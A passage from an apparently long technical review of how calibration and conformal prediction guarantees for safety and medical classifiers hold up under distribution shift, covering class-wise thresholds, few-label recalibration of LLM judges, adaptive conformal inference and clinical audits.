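| New camera angles | 60 | 92.4%, 92.8% | 82.6%, 89.7% | 80.3%, 87.5% | 4.2, 5.2 |
| New sensor | 5 | 50.1%, 49.4% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Noisy images | 100 | 83.8%, 82.4% | 56.4%, 70.6% | 38.7%, 66.9% | 2.6, 3.6 |
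| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1%, 97.4% | 81.5%, 89.3% | 19.2%, 86.4% | 1.6, 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2%, 94.5% | 86.9%, 78.0% | 45.6%, 61.7% | 4.9, 13.9 |

Class-wise thresholds helped the weak classes in four of the six tests but made the sets somewhat larger. With the new sensor they did almost nothing, and one of the five actions was hardly ever covered. On the sketches they raised the worst class's coverage, but average coverage for the weakest tenth of classes fell and the sets nearly tripled in size. Han and colleagues note that the outcome could not have been predicted from the old thresholds alone. Overall coverage would not have predicted it either, since the two shifts with the highest overall coverage had classes covered only 19% and 46% of the time under a single threshold.

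A few new labels can also be worse than many old ones. In a separate test on the new people, ordinary class-wise thresholds from 19 new labels per action covered the weakest tenth of actions 75.7% of the time, with 7.0 labels per set. Old class-wise thresholds, from about 334 examples per action, reached 79.3% with 4.6 labels per set. The new thresholds did better only from about 42 labels per action, or 2,500 in all. The audit needed even more labels. With 79 per action, its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds fitted to the same labels, and with 149 they were still 2.3 times as large.

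With 1,000 classes, even more labels are needed. Sharma and Dutta set class-wise thresholds for CLIP, the image model they had tested on drawings, using 15 labelled drawings per class, or 15,000 in total. The worst class had only about 53% coverage. Much of that shortfall is due to chance. Even if the method works exactly as designed, coverage with 15 labels varies so much that the worst of 1,000 classes would typically have a true coverage of about 62%. The audit would need 101 labels per class, or 101,000 in total, about twice the number of drawings in the data set.

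### Sixteen labels for a temperature

A probability curve has only one or two numbers to fit, so it needs far fewer labels than a set of thresholds. Afrin and Shihab tested how well a few labels work for language models acting as judges. Each judge reads a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then gives a probability that the other model's answer is correct. Their main experiment used eight small judges and eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. For each judge, they fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, which gave 448 transfers. They also fitted corrections on 16 labelled items from each new task instead. The table gives the average change in Brier score on 24 other items from the new task, and how often the correction made the score worse.

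| Correction | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, with reweighted data | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, then the odds correction with EM | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature, fitted on another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on 16 new labels | −0.136 | 12% |
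| Temperature, fitted on 16 new labels | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen new labels did much better than a transferred Platt curve. They did only slightly better than a transferred temperature, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped, although the new labels again did better when the judges graded answers from a different model. Reweighting the old data changed nothing because the texts from any two tasks were so different that the weights collapsed, as they did in Leong's test on safety classifiers.

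Even the best result, a fall of 0.171, only lowered the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. These small judges ranked correct answers above wrong ones only 61% of the time, and the fitted temperature mostly removed unjustified confidence. Recalibration was more useful for better judges. For four models with seven to nine billion parameters, Platt scaling on 16 new labels lowered the average from 0.299 to about 0.18, while a Platt curve from another task made the score worse in 55% of transfers.

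Afrin and Shihab also built a formal certificate of failure. The calibration error is at least as large as the gap between a judge's average stated probability and the true share of correct answers. The certificate estimates that gap from labelled samples of both tasks, then subtracts a margin for sampling error. With 16 labels per sample, the margin is about 2.7, but the gap can't exceed 1, so the certificate can never reject a calibration curve. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.10, it detected no harmful transfers with up to 256 labels and 12.8% of them with 1,024. It also can't confirm that a calibration curve is reliable, because failing to detect an error doesn't show that there is none. When few labels are available, Afrin and Shihab advise using them to fit the new temperature.

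Sixteen random labels would not be enough for a rare class. If 1% of items are harmful, 85% of random samples of 16 contain no harmful item, and fitting either curve to benign items alone gives the team no useful information about harmful ones. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) reports this effect for emotion classifiers moved between data sets. On one data set, about 50 random labels were nearly as good as the full set of new labels. On another, where each emotion was rare, small random samples often had no positive examples, but 25 labels were nearly enough when the sample was guaranteed to include both classes. On a third, more labels hardly helped, so the remaining error had another cause.

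A team that oversamples harmful items has to apply the odds correction to the fitted curve and should also reset its decision thresholds. When Afrin and Shihab applied a Platt curve from other tasks but kept the acceptance threshold at 0.5, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the decision cost rose by 44%.

### Learning where the old classifier fails

New labels can also be used to train a second, smaller model that predicts whether the old classifier's answer is correct for a given input. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) proposes training this audit model on part of the labelled deployment sample and setting the conformal threshold with the rest. All the calibration data come from deployment, so the usual guarantee of 90% average coverage holds.

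Zhou and colleagues use the audit model in two ways. The simpler way, when there are two classes, is to replace the classifier's probabilities. If the old classifier gives a message a 0.95 probability of being harmful but the audit model estimates only a 60% chance that "harmful" is right, the new probabilities are 0.6 for harmful and 0.4 for benign. The other way is to divide cases by the audit model's prediction, for example at 0.7, and set a separate threshold for each group.

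They tested both on artificial data, with 200 to 5,000 labelled cases, and on the CAMELYON17 tissue slides and small photographs, with 200 to 2,000. In each test, 90% of the deployment cases resembled the old data and 10% were shifted. Ordinary conformal sets, even with a new temperature, covered 90% of cases overall but too few of the cases on which the old classifier was unreliable. Retraining the classifier on the new labels improved coverage of those hard cases but made the sets large for easy cases too. The audit model did better on hard cases while keeping the sets small on average.

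The guarantee for hard cases depends on how well the audit model identifies them. Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage of the truly hard group can fall below the target by up to (1 + α)m/h, where m is the share of all cases that the audit model puts in the wrong group and h is the share that are hard. If 10% of cases are hard and the model misplaces 2% of all cases, coverage could fall 22 points short, so a 90% target guarantees only 68%. They acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train from very few labels, especially since some of those labels are needed to set the threshold.

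### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

All of these methods label one sample and then stop. If the data keep changing, the sample goes out of date. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the threshold after every case. At step t, the method uses the threshold for a coverage target of 1 − α_t. Once the true label arrives, it records err_t = 1 if the set missed the label and 0 if not, then updates:

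$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

With a 90% target and a step size of γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and each covered case raises it by 0.0005, which makes them slightly smaller. The two effects balance when one case in ten is a miss.

This rule controls the long-run miss rate for any sequence of data. If α_t falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, so the next set contains every label, can't miss, and pushes α_t up again. A similar argument applies when α_t rises above 1, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But α_t is just its starting value plus γ times the running total of α − err_t. The running total is therefore limited too, which gives

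$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

Starting from α₁ = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 cases, the miss rate could be as high as 28%. After 10,000, it is between 8.2% and 11.8%. A step size of 0.05 reduces the bound to 19/T, but then three misses in a row make the next set contain every label.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices, predicting a range for each day's volatility. They chose four of 12 stocks because a fixed target clearly failed on them. On those four, the adaptive method kept coverage over two-year windows within the range expected by chance. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the fixed target failed during the 2008 financial crisis but the adaptive one did not.

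Coverage can be right on average over time and still be poor for stretches. A rule that returns every label nine times and an empty set the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage but is useless. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) discusses a related criticism, first raised by Bastani and colleagues, that the adaptive method may alternate between sets that are too small and sets that are too large, so that the errors cancel out. In a burst of attacks, if every set misses until the threshold becomes infinite, the method misses the first 23 attacks. A long run of easy items beforehand makes this worse, because each covered item shrinks the sets a little.

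Average coverage can also meet the target while coverage of a rare class falls short, as it can with a fixed threshold. A team could run a separate α_t for each class, updated only on items of that class, and the same bound would apply to each. But in the bound for the harmful class, T would count only harmful items. With γ = 0.005, guaranteeing that coverage of harmful items is within five percentage points of the target would take 3,620 harmful items, or about 362,000 labelled messages if 1% are harmful.

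The step size is hard to choose because the best value depends on how fast the data are changing. In their later paper, Gibbs and Candès run several copies of the method with different step sizes and favour those that have done well recently. This limits the coverage error over shorter periods as well as in the long run. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several other methods for handling the step size.

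### When labels arrive only on request

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that never learn whether their own predictions were right, such as a moderator that isn't told whether a message it let through was harmful. For each item, the system either returns a prediction set or asks a person for the true label, but never both. This resembles a service that handles most prompts with a cheap classifier and sends a few to a human or a stronger model.

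The method randomly chooses which items to label. Each prediction set contains every label whose probability is within some margin of the most likely label's, and the method keeps a running score for each of several candidate margins. When a label arrives, the method raises the score of each margin whose set would have contained it, with larger increases for narrower margins. It scales up these increases to account for the items left unlabelled. For the next prediction, it picks a margin at random, favouring those with higher scores.

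For a stream of T items and M candidate margins, it labels a share of about T^(−1/3) and guarantees an expected coverage of at least

$$\beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln M}+1}{T^{1/3}}$$

where β is a number that the user chooses. Items sent for labelling count as misses, so the guarantee is slightly conservative.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts sorted into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. They trained a small language model only on ordinary prompts, then ran it on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 rewritten to get past a safety filter. Its accuracy was 78.5% on the ordinary prompts and 59.1% on the rewritten ones. With β = 0.75 and 64 margins, the sets covered 72.1% of the rewritten prompts and averaged 3.0 labels. With eight margins, coverage was 77.6%, but the sets averaged 5.75 labels. The method labelled about 5% of each stream. At the same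 coverage, adaptive conformal inference with a label for every prompt gave slightly smaller sets.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 32 margins, 6,404 prompts and β = 0.9, it ensures only 65% coverage. Reducing the shortfall to five points would take a stream of about 840,000 prompts, of which the method would label about 8,900. The guarantee also applies only to all classes together, and it assumes that the whole stream is fixed in advance, so it does not apply when an attacker changes prompts in response to what gets through.

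With random labelling, the rate also doesn't rise when an attack begins. Skalse and colleagues prove that varying the rate can't improve the worst-case guarantee, though it may help when the traffic has a pattern. One possible trigger for raising the rate is the alarm in Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. It uses a language model's internal numbers to test whether recent attack prompts look like any known attack method, and sounds only when even the best match is poor three times in a row. In tests it detected 46% of unseen methods, compared with 65% for a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. Adding either version to an existing guard led the system to escalate another 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. Once the alarm sounds, every later prompt in the stream goes to stricter review, where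 a person could label some of them, but the alarm doesn't correct any threshold.

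## Which reliability claims can a safety classifier support?

Developers often summarise a classifier's reliability in one figure, such as "90% coverage", "ECE 0.02" or "1% false positives". Each figure applies to a particular population, and none measures the accuracy of the decisions people make with the classifier.

### What the common claims mean

| Claim | Meaning | Changes it survives | Changes that can invalidate it |
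|---|---|---|---|
| 90% coverage | The sets contain the true label for at least 90% of cases, averaged over cases and calibration sets | New class proportions, if coverage is 90% in every class | New class proportions otherwise; milder or degraded cases |
| 90% coverage of harmful items | The same, among harmful items only | New class proportions; new kinds of benign item | Milder harm; new kinds of harm |
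| ECE 0.02 | Stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies by 2 percentage points on average | Few, because the true probability at each score must stay the same | New class proportions; milder, harder or degraded cases |
| 1% false positives | The classifier flags 1% of benign items | Harm that becomes rarer, more common or milder | New kinds of benign item; longer inputs; a model update |

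The share of flagged items that are benign depends on how common harmful items are, not only on the false-positive rate. When the harm classifier's threshold is set for a 1% false-positive rate, fewer than 3% of flagged items are benign if half of all items are harmful, but 73% are benign if 1% of all items are harmful.

A low ECE also means little when harm is rare, as the prompt-injection detectors showed. If 1% of items are harmful, a classifier that assigns every item a harm probability of 0 has an ECE of only 0.01 but detects none of the harmful items.

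### From coverage to the accuracy of decisions

Suppose a moderation team acts on every prediction set with a single label and sends the other items to human reviewers. Coverage of 90% does not imply 90% accuracy on the single labels, because a set with both labels always contains the true one and so raises coverage without helping the team decide.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the correct formula for two classes. An empty set always misses and a set with both labels never does, so all the other misses must come from single-label sets:

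$$\text{error rate of single-label sets} = \frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{single-label set})}$$

The table applies this to the harm classifier when half the items are harmful:

| Coverage target | Sets with both labels | Empty sets | Accuracy of single-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 7.7% | 86.6% |
| 90% | 13.6% | 0% | 88.4% |
| 95% | 31.1% | 0% | 92.7% |
| 99% | 61.8% | 0% | 97.4% |

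Accuracy is above the coverage target in the first row and below it in the others. The team would have to send 62% of items to reviewers to get 97% accuracy on the items it handles automatically.

The formula needs no labels, because the empty and single-label sets in a batch can be counted without them. With an ordinary split conformal method, the α in the formula should be the actual miss rate, which depends on the calibration set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers left out this adjustment.

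The formula also fails if deployment cases differ from the calibration cases. When the mean score of harmful items falls from 2 to 1, 82% of the harm classifier's sets have a single label. The formula then gives an error rate of 0.10/0.82, or 12%, but the real rate is 30%.

For safety, the most important errors are usually harmful items that get the set {benign}, because nobody looks at them again. The share of these among all cleared items depends on both the class proportions and how easy the harm is to recognise:

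| Deployment data | Harmful items that are cleared | Cleared items that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% harmful | 10% | 11.6% |
| 1% harmful | 10% | 0.13% |
| 50% harmful, milder harm | 39% | 34% |
| 1% harmful, milder harm | 39% | 0.51% |

With 1% harmful traffic, the team could truthfully report that 99.87% of cleared items are benign, but clearing every item unread would already give 99%. After the harmful items become milder, the figure is still 99.5%, even though the classifier clears almost four times as many of them. The share of harmful items that the classifier clears is a better figure to report because it doesn't change with the class proportions.

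### Releasing lung-cancer patients from review

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when prediction sets decide which patients a doctor reviews. The study used past records of 123 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer, 28 of whom had died within two years. Two models predicted whether each patient would die within two years, one from clinical data and the other from measurements taken from scans. Both models had been trained on a different group of patients with a higher death rate.

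The rule released a patient without review if the set contained only "survives", flagged the patient for urgent review if it contained only "dies", and sent everyone else to ordinary review. Li and colleagues split the 123 patients at random 200 times. In each split, they used 31 patients to correct the models' probabilities for the lower death rate, another 31 to set the conformal thresholds for a 90% target, and the remaining 61 to test the rule. The correction changed only the intercept of the log odds.

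| Model | Method | Patients reviewed | Share of those who died whom the rule released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | One threshold, no correction | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical | One threshold, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical | Class-wise thresholds | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Scans | One threshold, no correction | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Scans | One threshold, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Scans | Class-wise thresholds | 98.0% | 1.9% |

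For the clinical model, the correction more than halved the number of reviews, while overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. The rule now released 39% of the patients who went on to die, but a hospital that tracked only reviews and overall coverage would have seen a clear improvement. Of the released patients, 14.8% died, compared with 22.8% of the whole group, so the release decision was only modestly better than chance.

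The conformal guarantee held. The researchers set the thresholds on patients from the same group as the test patients, and overall coverage met the target. With a 22.8% death rate, 90% overall coverage guarantees only 56% coverage of the patients who die, and measured coverage of those patients was 61%. Most patients survived, so survivors' scores largely determined the single threshold. The correction lowered every predicted risk, which lowered the survivors' scores and therefore the threshold. As a result, many more prediction sets contained only "survives".

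The scan model's results suggest that the correction does not explain all of these failures. Li and colleagues use this model as a control because the correction hardly changed its results, but even without the correction, the model released about 41% of the patients who died. They also tried a conformal method that assumes label shift. With the scan model, this method sent only 8% of patients to review and released 84.5% of the patients who died.

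Class-wise thresholds released few of the patients who died, but only because they sent nearly everyone to review. A finite threshold for "dies" needs at least nine deaths, and 31 calibration patients included about seven on average. In 77% of splits there were fewer than nine, so every set contained "dies" and no one could be released. With 61 calibration patients there were nearly always enough deaths, but the clinical model still sent 85% of patients to review. With nine to 18 deaths, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one death to which the model gave a very low probability is enough to keep most patients in review.

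The audit is good evidence that this failure can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does. All 200 splits reuse the same 123 patients, whom Li and colleagues selected from 211 because their records were complete enough. Results varied widely between splits. In the worst 5% of splits with the corrected clinical model, the rule released at least 77% of the patients who died. Li and colleagues state that the audit is not a clinical validation.

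### A kidney-disease classifier in a second hospital

In the lung-cancer audit, the calibration and test patients came from the same group. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) applied classifiers for chronic kidney disease to patients from a different hospital without recalibrating them. Eniolade started with 400 patient records from a hospital in Vellore, India, where 62.5% of the patients had the disease, and used 279 to train five types of classifier, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. The second group was 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom had the disease. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing for these patients, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian training data.

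| Measure | Indian test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| ECE | 0.000 to 0.022 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| Coverage, 90% target | 80% to 98% | 21% to 25% |

Before the move, a developer could have reported an ECE of 0.02 for the logistic regression model. In Boston its ECE was 0.761.

The lower share of ill patients in Boston can't explain most of the failure, although Eniolade calls it the most direct cause of the miscalibration. The random forest's prediction sets missed the true label for only two of the 61 Indian test patients. Even if both were among the 23 healthy patients, label shift alone would have left coverage in Boston at about 93%, but measured coverage was 20.6%. Label shift also leaves AUROC unchanged, and here AUROC fell to chance.

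The logistic regression model probably labelled every Boston patient as ill. Each patient got a single label, and coverage was 23.7%, which is exactly the share of patients with the disease. The ECE of 0.761 is consistent with this, because giving all 97 patients a probability near 1 would produce an ECE of about 0.76.

The Boston data are a small demonstration subset of a larger hospital database, and Eniolade presents the test as a stress test, not as an estimate of performance in a real clinic. No careful hospital would have used these models with a quarter of the inputs missing for every patient. The study does show that models with near-perfect ECE and AUROC on one hospital's data can still fail completely elsewhere.

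An operator would need the true diagnoses to see coverage fall from 97% to 22%, a drop that Eniolade suggests would immediately warn them that the model is outside its valid range. Without the diagnoses, the logistic regression's output would have looked more decisive, because the share of single-label sets rose from 93% to 100%.

### How people read coverage guarantees

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people make decisions with data and models, has collected misreadings of conformal prediction from medical papers. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Hullman describes four:

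1. Some authors claim that the method measures uncertainty for each individual patient. The guarantee is only an average over patients.
2. Some describe the nonconformity score as a measure of how strange a new case is, as if it could detect distribution shift. But it only rates how well a label fits, so a mild harmful item can look quite ordinary.
3. Some write as if the versions built for distribution shift needed no assumptions. Even the least demanding version Hullman knows of requires the user to choose which kinds of shift to protect against.
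4. Some sceptics dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest one guarantees only average coverage, and ignore methods that protect particular classes or groups.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) provides a counterexample to the fourth misreading. Its method is designed to provide coverage where a classifier is confident but wrong, and it generally improved coverage within classes and demographic groups on several image data sets.

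Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, that it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to a decision maker's goals. The harm classifier's sets covered 34% of harmful items with a single threshold and 90% with class-wise thresholds. A moderator who knows only that overall coverage is 90% can't tell which of these figures applies.

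The computer scientist Ben Recht goes further, arguing that acting on predictions often changes the data, which breaks exchangeability, and that people can often correct a bad decision later anyway (reported in Hullman 2024, *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*). Hullman accepts these limitations but thinks prediction sets might still be useful. For example, a list of possible diagnoses might remind a hurried doctor of one they had overlooked, even if its stated coverage is wrong.

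Experiments on whether conformal sets help people make decisions have had mixed results. *Conformal prediction and people* (2024) describes a study from Hullman's lab in which participants labelled images with the help of a model's top guess, its top ten guesses or a conformal set with 95% coverage. On familiar kinds of image, the sets added little and sometimes reduced accuracy. On altered images, people did slightly better with the sets, although the sets contained about 17 labels on average for easy images and 61 for hard ones. The sets still included the correct label for about 95% of the altered images, so the study doesn't show how people fare when the coverage guarantee fails. A randomised trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee.

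Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) give the best theoretical reply in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They accept that calibrated probabilities are the right tool for someone who wants the best average result. But for someone who would accept a slightly worse average to be fairly sure of avoiding a bad result, they prove that prediction sets contain all the information needed, provided the sets are designed for the decision at hand. The best rule is then to choose the action whose worst result, over the labels in the set, is least bad.

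Suppose a moderation team gives 10 points to any correct decision, 7 to a human review, 4 to blocking a harmless message and 0 to letting a harmful one through. If the prediction set is {benign}, the team passes the message and expects 10 points. If the set contains both labels, the team chooses review, because its worst result is 7 points, compared with 4 for blocking and 0 for passing. With 90% coverage, at least 90% of messages earn at least as many points as the team expected.

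This answers Hullman's objection for people with that goal, but the goal can be a poor match for rare harms. The guarantee doesn't limit how bad the other 10% of results are. If 1% of messages are harmful, passing everything unread earns 10 points for 99% of messages. A team could avoid this by using class-wise thresholds, which provide a separate guarantee for harmful messages. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead minimises the expected loss in the worst case that the coverage guarantee allows, so the loss from a missed label counts too.

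### How much a clean test can prove

Even without distribution shift, a coverage guarantee that holds on average may not hold for the one calibration set a team has. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this on images of colon tissue with a 90% target. With only 10 calibration images, 19% of calibration sets gave less than 85% coverage, close to the 19.7% (0.85¹⁰) that theory predicts. With 200 images, shortfalls this large were almost gone.

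Proponents of conformal prediction largely concede the point. In a reply to Recht, *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, Cherian notes that the adjustment behind the exact guarantee is small compared with the random variation between calibration sets. Duchi (2025) proves in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* that a given calibration set is still very likely to give coverage close to the target. The problem is therefore serious mainly for rare classes, where a team may have only ten examples.

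Small samples limit claims about missed harm in the same way. Suppose a team tests a classifier on n harmful items and it misses none. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a safety classifier misses none of 300 harmful test items, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1% by the rule of three. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%. At a 1% miss rate, a service that receives a million harmful messages a year would miss 10,000 of them. To support a claim of 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 harmful items without a miss.

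The calculation assumes that the test items are independent random draws from the harmful items in deployment. Three hundred rewordings of ten prompts are much weaker evidence than 300 separate prompts. The team also can't draw its test items only from messages the classifier flagged, because that sample contains no misses. If 1% of traffic is harmful, finding 300 harmful items by random sampling requires labelling about 30,000 messages.

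A team that has done this can say: "In a random sample of May's traffic, the classifier caught all 300 harmful messages, so we are 95% confident that it missed less than about 1% of the harmful messages that month." The claim includes its population, date and sample size, but it doesn't cover June, when the harm may be subtler. Kladny and colleagues note that the standards and guidance behind medical-device regulation in the United States and Europe stress continuous monitoring, and that FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, requires calibrated uncertainty outputs. A single calibration before launch may formally satisfy the guideline, but it can't show that the outputs are still calibrated a year later.

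The team can make its claim last longer by testing each severity level separately. If harmful messages fall into four tiers, from low to extreme, and the classifier misses none of about 440 messages in each, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% in all four at once. That takes about 1,750 harmful messages instead of 300. The limit then holds for any mixture of the tiers, even after a shift from extreme to mild harm, but new wording or a new type of attack within a tier could still invalidate it.
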